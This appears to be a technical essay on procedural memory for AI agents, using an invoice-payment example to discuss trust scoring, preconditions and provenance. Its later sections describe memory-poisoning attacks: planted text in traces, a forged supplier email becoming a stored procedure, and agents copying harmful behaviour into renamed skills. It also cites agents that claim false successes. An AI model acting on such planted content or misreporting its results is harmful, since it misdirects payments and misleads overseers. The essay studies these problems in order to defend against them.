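Search multiplies *w* by a text score, which measures how well the procedure's description matches the request. If the invoice procedure has a text score of 10 and a weight of 0.60, its final score is 6.0. A procedure for paying rent with a text score of 6 and a weight of 0.95 gets 5.7, so the invoice procedure ranks first. After one failed payment, the invoice procedure's final score would fall to 5.0, and the agent would see the rent procedure first, although it is the wrong one for the task.

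Because the weight only changes the order of the results, it also can't remove a bad procedure from them. If the library has only one procedure for paying suppliers, that procedure comes first no matter how often it has failed.

### When a good history hides a new fault

If the procedure has paid 40 invoices without a failure, and the bank then changes its form and the next five payments all fail, the trust value falls from 0.91 to about 0.77. The procedure no longer works, but its trust value is still higher than the 0.72 of a procedure that has worked ten times out of ten.

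The search weight changes just as slowly. With *k* = 4 and one supporting family, it goes from 0.95 to 0.86. A new procedure written for the new form starts at 0.50, and with equal text scores the broken procedure would need 41 failures in a row to fall below it. Zep's curator has a faster route than the counts. It can record a conflict between new evidence and a stored procedure, which removes the procedure from search until the conflict is resolved.

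One remedy is to count only recent trials. If the software counts the last ten, the five failures give a trust value of 0.24, but even ten successes would give only 0.72. Reaching a threshold of 0.90 requires a window of at least 35 trials, which would still give 0.71 after the same five failures. A short window can also make the software overreact to a single failure. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a system called PSN that reverses a tentative change to a skill if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. One failure after a perfect record is enough to trigger this, and a skill that works 90% of the time will fail at least once in three tasks about 27% of the time. That may be acceptable for a tentative change, because the earlier version is still available.

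Discounting keeps the whole history but gives older outcomes less weight. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, multiply each past outcome by *γ* raised to the power of its age, where *γ* is at most 1 and age is measured from the latest outcome in the comparison. They use this to choose how an agent should draw on its past runs, but the same calculation works for a procedure's record. With *γ* = 0.9 and age counted in trials, the 40 successes and five failures give a weighted success rate of 0.59, compared with 0.89 when all trials count equally. Because age is measured from the latest outcome and not from today's date, the weighted rate of a procedure that nobody has used for a year stays the same, even though the bank may well have changed its form in that time.

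A third option is change detection, which tests whether the success rate has shifted instead of estimating its average. The cumulative sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control, keeps a running total that never goes below zero. Suppose a working procedure succeeds 95% of the time and a broken one 50%. Each failure is then ten times as likely under the broken rate, so it adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to the total. Each success adds ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64. With an alarm level of 4, two failures in a row trigger the alarm, however many successes came before them. The test occasionally raises a false alarm, for example when the bank's website is down for an afternoon.

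All three methods work only if somebody has noticed a failure, so they will not detect a mistaken payment of £41.80 that the log records as a success.

### How errors spread through memory

Agents tend to copy past runs, so a failed run recorded as a success is worse than an isolated mistake. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another planned short driving routes, and the third identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. Each memory contained a past task and the agent's full output, not a distilled procedure.

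Xiong and colleagues compared four ways of adding to an agent's memory: add nothing, add every run, add the runs that a language model accepted, or add the runs that matched the known correct answer closely enough. The last method stood in for a careful human reviewer. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

| Runs added to memory | Medical records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
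|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Those a model accepted | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Those matching the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strict check was best for all three agents. For medical records, the model's acceptance was just the agent's own signal that it had finished, but filtering by it still more than doubled accuracy compared with saving everything. A self-report can therefore be a useful filter, but the driving agent did worse when it saved memories a model had approved than when it saved no new ones.

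Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to "experience-following", meaning that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

Xiong and colleagues' next comparison is more convincing. For each driving run, they kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored routes with the correct ones. The agent performed worse with its own routes from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on a model's approval, because wrong routes influenced new ones, which the agent then saved and retrieved. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 runs the agent did slightly better with its own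 routes than with the correct ones. When the researchers added random errors to the starting examples, performance dropped within 500 runs, even though the agent saved nothing new.

Using a weak judge to choose which memories to delete also does damage. Xiong and colleagues removed memories that had led to poor results on later tasks. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.33% to 67.67% when they used known answers to judge the results, but fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when they used a model. They suggest that the model's judgments sometimes led to helpful examples being deleted.

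The models in these tests are old, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 models, but related work suggests the tendency persists. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents with and without experience of earlier tasks after something in their environment changed, such as a field name or the direction of a priority scale. It used six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, and registered its predictions in advance. Every prediction about the direction of an effect held, though this doesn't show how large the effects are.

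*The Memory Trap* (2026) studied notes that agents kept from harmless earlier sessions. The notes raised GPT-5.6's rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons that tested how freely it acted without asking. Claude models were more likely to generalize from a permission, with 69 to 94% of their notes about permissions stating a standing rule, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6. An accounts agent that generalized this way could record the approval of one payment to Harrow as approval of every payment to Harrow.

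More memory can eventually make an agent worse. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), an existing method called ReasoningBank scored higher on new tasks at first, then lower as it processed more source tasks. The paper's own method kept improving, so the decline isn't inevitable. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in conversations with two small models and found that the errors' effect faded over later rounds. But an error could disappear from a model's answers and remain in its memory, so the memory may still be faulty after a few correct runs. Deleting the faulty entry may not fix the problem either. Wang and colleagues point out that a new summary of the runs it influenced can recreate it.

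### What a success count leaves out

A high success rate may only mean that the agent uses the procedure on easy invoices. Suppose the agent correctly pays 95% of plain invoices and 45% of awkward ones, with or without the procedure. It uses the procedure on 90 plain invoices and 10 awkward ones, and works without it on 10 plain and 40 awkward ones. The expected success rate is 90% with the procedure and 55% without it. A manager who looked only at those two figures would wrongly attribute the 35-point difference to the procedure.

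Chalef and colleagues saw a similar gap in EnterpriseOps-Gym. A strong model first attempted the tasks, Zep compiled procedures from the strong model's verified successes, and weaker models then did the same tasks. Runs in which a weaker model read the procedure for that very task passed 62.6 to 83.3% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 28.3 to 47.2% for runs that used only procedures from other tasks. Part of this gap reflects task difficulty, because the first group consisted mostly of tasks that the strong model had solved, and those were easier. On the tasks the strong model had solved, the pass rate was 11.0 to 18.2 percentage points higher with procedures than without. The runs with procedures also had a longer prompt and an extra tool, so the procedures may not account for all of that gain.

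Frequent use doesn't show that a procedure works either. Li cites a benchmark in which high rates of skill use did not guarantee a benefit. An agent's own report of success is also less reliable on easy tasks, where Advani found more false successes. In these cases, agents claimed to be finished after very little exploration.

Zep's definition of a trial introduces another bias because it excludes uses that the agent abandoned and uses with an unknown outcome. Suppose the agent starts ten payments, completes six and abandons four because the bank's page does not look as expected. Zep counts six successes in six trials, which gives a trust value of 0.61. Counting the four abandoned runs as failures would give 0.31. A procedure with good stop conditions can therefore break and keep its score, because the agent stops before a failure is recorded. The software should count abandoned runs separately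 and alert someone when they become more frequent.

The company wants to know how much more often the agent pays correctly with the procedure than it would have without it on the same invoices. Trial counts don't include the success rate without the procedure. To estimate it, the company could give the agent test invoices in a copy of the payment system, with the procedure available for a random half of them. Zep does not run such tests itself, because it would need a safe environment and the tool credentials for every customer's software. A customer can run them and require a passing result before Zep admits a procedure.

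## Working out the conditions a procedure depends on

The invoice record lists "company rules" as the basis for its preconditions because they could not be worked out from the traces. The trace of 3 March shows that the invoice was open, but also that it was a PDF, that it came to £4,180 and that the agent paid it before noon. Anyone in accounts knows which of these facts matter, but a program that learns from traces lacks that knowledge. Researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s.

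Computer scientists write a claim about what a program achieves as a Hoare triple, {*P*} *S* {*Q*}. It means that if the precondition *P* holds and the program *S* runs to completion, the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. For the invoice procedure, *S* is the list of steps and *Q* is the purpose in the record, which is that the supplier has received the full amount of one approved invoice, once.

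A vague *Q*, like a vague purpose, makes the triple useless. The triple also doesn't guarantee that *S* finishes. If the bank's website hangs halfway, the triple is still true, but Harrow doesn't have the money.

With *S* and *Q* fixed, the task is to find *P*. A full description of the office on the morning of 3 March might work, but those exact conditions won't recur, so the agent could never reuse the procedure. An empty *P* would let the agent pay anything. The most useful *P* admits every situation in which the steps are certain to work and no others. Edsger Dijkstra called this the weakest precondition. A trace records one situation in which the steps worked, but it doesn't show which other situations *P* should admit.

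### Triangle tables and kernels

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes work with a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot's planner, STRIPS, already had a description of every action, which gave the researchers an advantage over anyone who starts from a bare trace. Each description consists of a precondition, an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. To go through door *d* from room *r*₁ to room *r*₂, the robot must be in *r*₁ and the door must connect the two rooms. The action deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. STRIPS builds a plan by proving that each action's precondition holds at that point in the plan, and it saves the facts that each proof used, which are the conditions the plan depends on.

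The system stores them in a triangle table, which has a row and a column for each step. The table below is a simplified version for the invoice procedure and treats entering and submitting the payment as one step. Each row lists the conditions a step needs, and the column shows where each condition comes from. A full triangle table would also include facts that a step adds but no later step uses.

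| Needed for | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the invoice | Portal login works | | | | |
| 2. Match it to the purchase order | Purchase order exists | Invoice on file | | | |
| 3. Read the account number | Register has a confirmed account | | | | |
| 4. Pay | Current approval; no payment in progress | Invoice on file | Valid match | Account number | |
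| Goal | | | | | Invoice paid |

Kernel *i* contains every condition that the steps from *i* to the end need but do not supply themselves. In the table, it covers row *i* and all the rows below it, but only the "True at the start" column and the columns for steps before *i*. Kernel 3 contains the confirmed account in the register, the current approval, the absence of a payment in progress, the invoice on file and the valid match. Kernel 1 is the whole "True at the start" column, so it is the precondition of the complete procedure. Kernel 5, the last, contains only "invoice paid".

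A separate program, PLANEX, carries out the plan. Before each action, it checks the kernels from the highest number down and stops at the first one that is true. If that is the highest-numbered kernel, the run ends because the goal holds. If it is a lower kernel *i*, PLANEX performs step *i* and scans again. If no kernel is true, STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Suppose a colleague paid Harrow on Monday and the agent starts on Tuesday. Kernel 5 is already true, so the run ends before step 1. Now suppose nobody has paid, but a buyer changes the purchase order just after step 3, which cancels the match. Kernels 5, 4 and 3 are false and kernel 2 is true, so the run resumes at the matching step. After the new match, kernel 4 is true because the agent still has the account number, so the run goes straight to the payment. If the approval lapses, kernels 1 to 4 become false and the agent cannot pay.

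This rule needs more care with payments than with boxes, because PLANEX repeats a step whose result has not appeared. Pushing a box twice usually does no harm. But an invoice remains unpaid while the bank holds the payment for a second employee to release, so without the condition "no payment in progress", kernel 4 would stay true and the agent would submit the payment again. If the condition is included, submitting the payment deletes it. No kernel is then true until the bank settles or rejects the payment, and the agent has to wait or ask. The description of each step must therefore include what the step makes false as well as what it makes true.

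PLANEX counts a kernel as true only if it can prove the kernel's conditions from its stored model of the world. The accounts agent's model is mostly the ledger, so if the colleague forgot to enter Monday's payment there, the agent cannot prove kernel 5 and will pay Harrow a second time.

### Which values may change

A stored procedure should also work for other suppliers, so some names and numbers in the trace should become blanks. Fikes and colleagues rejected replacing all of them because some values have to stay. In one of their examples, the robot goes from room R1 to room R2 and then makes a special push that only moves objects from R2 to R1. If R2 were replaced with a blank, the plan could send the robot to a room where the push does not work.

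Simple blanks can also make a plan too narrow by requiring values to match when they only happened to be the same in the original case. In the original box-fetching plan, the robot pushed the box into the room where the robot had started, but any room next to the box's room would have worked.

Their system first replaces every occurrence of a value with its own blank, even if the same value occurs twice. It then repeats the original proofs and merges two blanks or puts a value back only where a proof requires it. In the box example, the proofs require the robot to arrive in the room that contains the box, but its starting room and the box's destination can vary.

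The same method, applied to the March trace, would require the invoice, the purchase order and the register entry to name the same supplier. It would keep "pounds" if the description of the bank's form allowed no other currency. A summary that just replaces "Harrow" with a blank contains neither condition.

Sometimes two values must differ. Fikes and colleagues describe a plan to push two boxes to two places. If both blanks take the same box, the planner derives that the box will be in two places at once, so the stored version has to include the condition *box*₁ ≠ *box*₂. Similarly, when one employee submits a payment and another releases it, the trace contains two names, but the general procedure also needs the rule that they are different people.

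According to a recent blog post, also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, two ideas from the 1972 work can still produce planning policies that beat the state of the art. One of them is replacing values with blanks. The post advertises its writer's own paper, so the claim needs an outside check.

### Proving why the example worked

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, made the use of proofs into a general method for learning from one example. Mooney and Bennett (1986) compared it with an abstract version of the STRIPS procedure and treated both as ways to generalize an explanation. The method takes four inputs:

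- the goal concept, which is what the program should learn to recognize
- one example of it
- a domain theory, meaning rules and facts about the subject
- an operationality criterion, which limits the answer to terms that the program can readily evaluate.

Their main example is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another, in this case a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The goal concept defines stacking as safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 unless there is better information. The program proves that the box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, so the stack is safe. The proof does not use the colours, so the general rule leaves them out. The program then works back through the proof to find which other values would also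 have worked, and concludes that an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

Mitchell and colleagues mention Dijkstra's weakest precondition as a related idea, but their rule is narrower because it covers only the way the example succeeded. Stacking a heavy box on a sturdy table may also be safe, but the rule leaves that case out because the proof never used the part of the definition about fragility. The rule also inherits any error in the theory. For example, it allows a box of weight 4 to be stacked on an end table of weight 3, even though the box is heavier.

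For the invoice, a domain theory could start with three rules. A payment settles an open invoice if the amount equals the total and the account belongs to the supplier. The company may make the payment if a current approval names the supplier and covers the amount. An account belongs to a supplier if the register marks it as confirmed. A program can use these rules to prove that the March payment was correct. The general version of the proof replaces £4,180 with any total within the approved limit and 3 March with any date before the approval ends, and it omits the file type and the time of day.

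The rule about accounts comes from the operationality criterion. Software can't observe who owns an account, but it can read a field in the register, so the learned precondition is only as reliable as the phone call that the field is based on.

The great strength of this method is that it needs only one trace, but the theory it relies on takes a lot of work to build. Mitchell and colleagues thought it clear that intelligent agents would have the knowledge they needed for many problems. In an ordinary office, some of that knowledge is in written policies and some is only in employees' heads, and it is rarely in a form that a program can use in a proof.

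### Keeping the reasons for each choice

Another option is to store the reasoning and generalize later. Carbonell (1983) proposed this approach, called derivational analogy. A program solves a new problem by recreating the decisions that worked on a similar one, together with the justification for each. Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, built a full version for a planning system.

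At each decision, the planner records its choice, the alternatives, and its reasons for picking one and rejecting the others. When it reuses the case, it tests whether those reasons still hold, repeats the choices where they do, and can skip or adapt the rest. A planner that stores only a fixed sequence of actions can't run this test, because it has no record of the reasons.

In one test problem, a rocket that can fly only from A to B has to deliver two objects. If the planner sends the rocket with only one object, it cannot deliver the other, because the rocket cannot return. The stored case records failed attempts like this and their causes, so the planner need not repeat them on a similar problem. In experiments, the method reduced the planner's work most on problems with the same structure as a stored problem, and less on problems that shared only part of that structure.

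In June, the accounts agent typed 61250 for an invoice of £612.50 because the form asked for pence. If the record includes that reason, software can check that the form still asks for pence before the next payment. If the bank goes back to pounds, only this choice needs review. The reason works as a precondition for that step, so a failed check shows which step to reconsider.

The recorded reasons may be poor, though. Veloso and Carbonell allow for arbitrary choices and describe the recorded cause of a failure as the best attribution so far, which may be only indirectly related to what went wrong.

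A procedure's conditions are harder to work out when a language model chose the steps. The planner's reasons come straight from the search that produced the choice, but a language model explains a choice by writing more text, which may not describe what led to it. Zep's traces contain only observable events and no hidden model reasoning, as Chalef and colleagues state, so a reason is recorded only if it appears in a message, a tool call or a result.

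### When a language model writes the conditions

Jiang and colleagues see STRIPS preconditions as a forerunner of the applicability condition in a modern skill. The main difference, they note, is that classical planners assume a world described in symbols, while language-model agents act on observations in ordinary language. Such an agent usually has no add or delete lists, and it constructs no proofs. It relies on what the model learned in training and on the documents and traces in its context, instead of the domain theory.

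Having a model infer conditions from one trace is probably good enough when those conditions are common knowledge. A model that reads one trace of a payment will likely suggest that the invoice must be open, because bookkeeping texts imply it. But it can't learn from its training that this company's bank holds certain payments until a second employee approves them.

Jiang and colleagues add that many implementations replace the yes-or-no condition with a score between 0 and 1 and a threshold. Like Skill-Pro's similarity score, this suits deciding whether a document is an invoice, but not whether the company has already paid.

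More traces can partly substitute for a theory by ruling out possible preconditions. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts were true in a successful trace, and the real precondition is that some subset of them must be true. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets, from none of the facts to all ten. If a second run succeeds with five of the facts false, the procedure does not need those five, and only 2⁵ = 32 subsets remain.

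Successful runs can only rule conditions out. Showing that a condition is necessary takes a failed run, which has to resemble a successful one. If a run fails and only one of the ten facts is different, that fact must be part of the precondition, which leaves 512 combinations. If five facts are different, at least one of them is necessary, but this excludes only 32 combinations and leaves 992. The best comparison is therefore between a failed attempt and a successful retry in which almost nothing changed except the cause of the failure. This reasoning holds only if a missing condition caused the failure. If a random network fault caused it, the program would learn a false rule.

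Comparing traces will never reveal some conditions. If the agent pays Harrow in July, after the approval has lapsed, the bank accepts the payment and Harrow confirms it. The log then contains a success without a current approval, and by the reasoning above the program should delete the approval from the precondition. The comparison reveals only the conditions the bank enforces, and the company requires more than those. Rules about permission have to come from people or policy documents, and no number of successful traces should override them.

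In Zep, Chalef and colleagues give the drafting model failed attempts as contrast, but by default each failed attempt goes into only one round of compilation. The model may therefore never receive a failure from April together with the June success that would explain it, unless the first round wrote the failure into a procedure.

Skill-Pro revises its conditions in batches. After each run that used a skill, a model attributes the outcome to the activation condition, the steps or the termination condition, and suggests a change. Another model call combines the suggestions, keeps those that recur and drops those peculiar to one run. This keeps a single unusual run from distorting the skill, but it may also lose a rare condition. If one invoice in forty had already been paid by hand, the need to check for this may show up in only one run, and the suggestion would be dropped as an exception.

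Mi and colleagues then compare the revised skill *ω*′ with the old one *ω* on past runs, using the ratio

*ρ* = *π*(*a* | *s*, *ω*′) / *π*(*a* | *s*, *ω*)

where *π* is the probability that the model takes the recorded action *a* in situation *s*. A ratio above 1 means that the new text makes the action more likely, which is good if the action led to a high reward. But all these runs come from situations in which the agent had already chosen the old skill. The ratio is thus a better test of new steps than of a new activation condition, which decides whether the agent should choose the skill in the first place.

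Scores for whole procedures are a poor measure of how good their conditions are. In SkillsBench, agents did slightly worse with skills they had written themselves, but a task can fail because of either a wrong step or a wrong precondition, and the score doesn't distinguish them. Zep's three main benchmarks are not a good test of the conditions either. Chalef and colleagues used tasks that the compiler had already seen, and they listed the procedures in the agent's prompt without calling Zep's search, so its filters on tools and environments were not used. A direct test would give agents a stored procedure and a mix of cases, some of which break exactly one condition, and count how often they ran the procedure when a condition wasn't met and how often they refused unnecessarily.

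### Conditions that nobody listed

Even a perfect domain theory would leave what McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and a boat that doesn't leak. Somebody can always add another condition, and a rule that stated them all would be almost impossible to apply. The invoice procedure also requires that the bank is not closed for a holiday, that Harrow has not gone bankrupt overnight and that no court has frozen its account.

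McCarthy's answer is to assume that nothing prevents an action except what the known facts imply. For payments, the general rule would be:

for every invoice *x* and situation *s*, if nothing prevents pay(*x*) in *s*, then *x* is paid in the situation that results.

The company then lists the obstacles it knows about, such as a lapsed approval. Circumscription is a formal rule for adding the assumption that there are no others. A new fact can overturn the conclusion. McCarthy distinguished puzzles, where the assumption is part of the rules, from real life, where it is a conjecture.

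He also doubted that probabilities could replace the assumption, because people picture the normal case before they have thought of the unusual ones. A history of trials partly resolves this doubt. Thirty-five payments without a failure are evidence about all obstacles together, including the ones nobody has named, but only for payments made in similar circumstances.

Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* uses the standard example of a potato in a car's tail pipe, which stops the engine from starting. Checking the pipe first does not guarantee that the car will start, since someone could block the pipe while the driver walks to the front door. Similarly, a colleague can pay an invoice after the accounts agent reads the ledger but before it submits the payment.

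Thielscher also explains why a program needs to do more than assume as few obstacles as possible. Suppose the agent freezes a supplier's account in the register and then tries to pay that supplier. The payment should fail, but a program that only counts obstacles finds two possibilities with one obstacle each: the freeze blocked the payment, or some unknown fault stopped the freeze and the payment went through. Thielscher's remedy is to consider causes. The program should assume that the freeze worked, because the freeze explains a blocked payment and nothing explains a failed freeze.

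A default assumption is reasonable as long as its failure is visible, because the agent can then drop it. Thielscher distinguishes obstacles that make an action impossible from those that let it go ahead without its usual effect. A missing "Pay" button makes payment impossible, so the failure is visible. If a form turns £4,180 into £41.80, the payment still goes through, and the agent will keep relying on its assumption and paying the wrong amount unless somebody checks the amounts.

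Monitoring the run can catch unlisted obstacles because it compares actual results with expected ones, whatever caused the difference. Comparing the total on the review page with the expected total catches both a changed form and a typing mistake. Fikes and colleagues noted that many execution problems would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every action, but they thought this would take too many resources. A language-model agent comes close to doing this because it reads each result before choosing the next step, although having the procedure in its context makes it more likely to follow the recorded steps. Monitoring has to happen before the irreversible step, so the review page is useful but Harrow's receipt comes too late. Monitoring also fails when the wrong result looks right, as when a thief's account number appears on the page.

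Zep instead limits a procedure with a single supporting attempt family to environments where it has worked, which avoids having to list everything that could go wrong. A procedure learned from one payment in pounds through one bank's form would not be available for a different bank's software. The service can widen the scope as further attempts succeed. The restriction blocks some useful runs, because the procedure would have worked for most suppliers who use the same form. It also depends on how much detail the record gives about an environment. If the entry records only "bank payment form", the June form counts as the same environment as the March one. The restriction does nothing to prevent a duplicate payment, because an invoice that a colleague has already paid involves the same tools as an open one.

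No list of conditions can be complete, so the company has to decide which ones to write down. The most important are those that could fail without anyone noticing or with consequences that can't be undone: the invoice is unpaid, no payment for it is in progress, the approval is current, and the account is Harrow's. Software can check most of these just before the payment. Conditions such as a working portal or the bank being open are less important to record, because the agent would lose only a few minutes if it discovered the problem during the task.

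## Where the procedure came from

Before a payment, software can check that the account number matches the one in the supplier register. This check won't catch a fraud if an employee copied the register entry from a forged email, because both numbers come from the thief. Only the number's history would reveal the problem, so the record has to show where each value came from and what happened to it on the way.

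### The lineage of the invoice procedure

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such histories in 2013. The model, called PROV, has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with a history, such as an email, a trace or one version of a procedure.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. A payment run is an activity.
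- An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Both the accounts agent and the finance manager are agents in this sense.

Derivation links an entity to an earlier one used to make it. Invalidation marks when an entity stops being available for use, for example because someone deleted it or it expired.

In the version of the invoice story with the forged email, the lineage looks like this:

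| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email announcing a new account | Sending | Unknown | Somebody using Harrow's name |
| Trace of 3 March | First payment run | The email, the invoice, the purchase order | Accounts agent, on behalf of the finance manager |
| Summary | Summarizing | The trace | A language model |
| Stored procedure, version 1 | Admission to the library | The summary | The library software |

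Someone who doubts the account number in step 3 can trace it up the table to the email. Reading down the table after discovering the forgery shows what else needs review. Both searches work only if the record of every activity includes what it used.

PROV distinguishes use from derivation. The payment run used the purchase order and the email, but the account number derives only from the email. In ordinary software, a programmer can see which input ends up in which output. A language model reads everything in its context window together, and the log doesn't show which document a sentence in its output came from. The system therefore has to estimate derivation or assume every input contributed.

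Knowing that the account number came from the email doesn't show that the email is a good reason to use it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on PROV, separates what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The survey proposes a "candidate" link, which marks only a possible contribution, for cases where content flowed from a document into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the document supports the claim. The link between the email and the account number should remain a candidate until somebody has checked with Harrow.

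PROV has no rule that invalidates whatever derives from an invalid entity. If the IT department deletes the forged email, PROV can record that the email is no longer available, but the account number remains in step 3. A company that wants to withdraw everything derived from the email has to add its own rule.

### What a summary leaves out

The trace of 3 March shows the agent copying a number from an outside email. The summary gives it as Harrow's account number without its source, so nothing there would lead a reader or a scanner to flag it. In *SkillJack* (2026), a model judge flagged every raw trace that contained planted content but only 44.4% of the skills extracted from such traces. An admission check should therefore cover the trace as well as the finished procedure.

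A summary can distort its source even when no attacker is involved. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authorized summarizer can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. The survey cites the PASB benchmark, in which agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

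A summary can also preserve a statement without recording what kind of statement it was. "Use the new account from now on" is a request in a supplier's email, but it becomes an instruction to the agent when it is copied into a procedure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes AuthMemBench, a test of this problem that keeps the statement and the later task the same and varies only the authority of the source. The results show that a memory system can preserve the statement but lose the information about whether the agent may treat it as a user's fact, an observation or a standing instruction. Ding and colleagues cite work on agents whose plain-text memory had lost its sources. Those agents attributed facts to the wrong source and assumed authority that nobody had given them.

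### Why a name and an author are not enough

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 153 cover provenance, about twice as many as cover authority. Most of them keep static logs. Such a log records who wrote an entry and when, but after a forgery the company needs to know which other entries descend from the email. Ding and colleagues found that very few works maintain lineage as a structure that software can search and prune. The least covered topic was how to preserve lineage through summarizing.

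*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that focuses on which agent wrote each memory. It stores four provenance fields with each one: the agent that created it, the protocol the agent used, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes with dates and agent names. An agent's trust score falls when it writes contradictory or suspicious entries. In simulated tests, a malicious agent ended with a score of 0.05, while honest agents averaged 0.95. The provenance fields let a company isolate everything a bad agent wrote.

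Neither the score nor the list of changes would help with the forged email. The accounts agent is honest and has written many correct entries, so its score would be high when it saves the thief's account number. The list of changes would show the accounts agent but not the email.

Names are no more reliable, because agents write new procedures by imitating old ones. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that in three of the six models they tested, harmful behaviour persisted after they removed the original skills, because the agents had already copied it into new skills under new names. Each copy had an honest author, and a search for the old name would have missed it. Flaws in reasoning can also persist without malicious code. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) notes that removing a flawed skill leaves behind the skills that inherited the flaw. Chen and colleagues conclude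 that a skill's current name or author does not establish that its behaviour is legitimate. A library needs links from each version back to its sources.

### How far planted content travels

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often one planted text affects an agent's later work. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted a text in one session, and watched the sessions that followed. They compared five memory systems, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

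When all the tasks in a sequence were of the same type, the agent acted on the planted text in 7.8 to 21.0% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. With a strengthened version, it did so in 9.3 to 46.3%. Four of the systems stored the original version in almost every run, so they differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved the text in 90% of later tasks, and Graphiti, which returns short extracted facts, did so in 33%. In one Graphiti run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the database held the text word for word, but the facts that reached the agent omitted it. Condensing a source can therefore remove harmful content by chance, but it can also hide where the content came from.

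The planted text also spread to new entries. In 18 to 40% of the later tasks where the first version reappeared, at least some of it came from entries the memory system had written or changed after the original session. The range was 37 to 63% for the strengthened version. Deleting the original entry would have left these copies in place.

Yang and colleagues also ran sequences that mixed all four types of task, once with an empty memory and again with a memory that already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. This history weakened the effect of the planted text in every system. The table shows the results with the history.

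| Memory system | Later tasks in which the text came back | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Letta changed the most. Without the history, the text came back in 55.7% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in about 15%. With the history, the agent never acted on it. But a low rate per task can still mean frequent harm over a long period. With Memora, the agent acted on the text in about 5% of later tasks, yet this affected almost half of the sequences.

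For A-MEM and Memora, the history helped because the search covered more entries and returned the planted text less often. When the search did return it, the agent acted on it about as often as before, in just over one case in ten. An accounts office may get less protection from its history than these figures suggest, because a request to pay Harrow closely matches an entry about paying Harrow, and unrelated conversations would do little to lower that entry's rank. Yang and colleagues tested general memories and did not evaluate defences, so the figures may not apply to a procedure library with an admission check.

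Agents in the runs with a history also completed their ordinary tasks about as well as usual, so a company that monitored only the success rate would probably not have noticed the planted text.

### Labels that follow the text

One defence is to give every item a trust level and let the level follow the content through each summary. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a computer security researcher, described a rule of this kind for protecting data from corruption. A result is trusted no more than its least trusted input:

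label(result) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input *n*))

Suppose the company gives a 2 to its own records and its employees' instructions, a 1 to output from tools it has audited, and a 0 to anything from outside. The purchase order has a 2 and the forged email a 0. The trace of 3 March used both, so it gets the lower score, 0, as do the summary and the stored procedure. If payments require at least a 1, software will refuse to pay based on this procedure, even though nobody has discovered the forgery.

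In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) build a memory system on this idea. They say that an earlier system, Fides, applies labels while an agent is planning but doesn't preserve them when a model writes a summary into memory. Each MemLineage entry records its writer, its trust level, the entries it derives from and an estimate of how much each contributed. It also contains hashes of the source data and of the context at the time of writing. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. The writer signs the whole record, and an append-only log stores the entry's hash.

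MemLineage is more lenient than Biba's rule. It counts a link between two entries as strong only if the estimated contribution reaches a threshold *τ*. An entry becomes untrusted if a path of only strong links connects it to an outside source. The agent can still read an untrusted entry, but software blocks any sensitive action that relies on it. So the accounts agent could use the forged email to answer the question "Has Harrow written to us about its bank details?" but not to make a payment.

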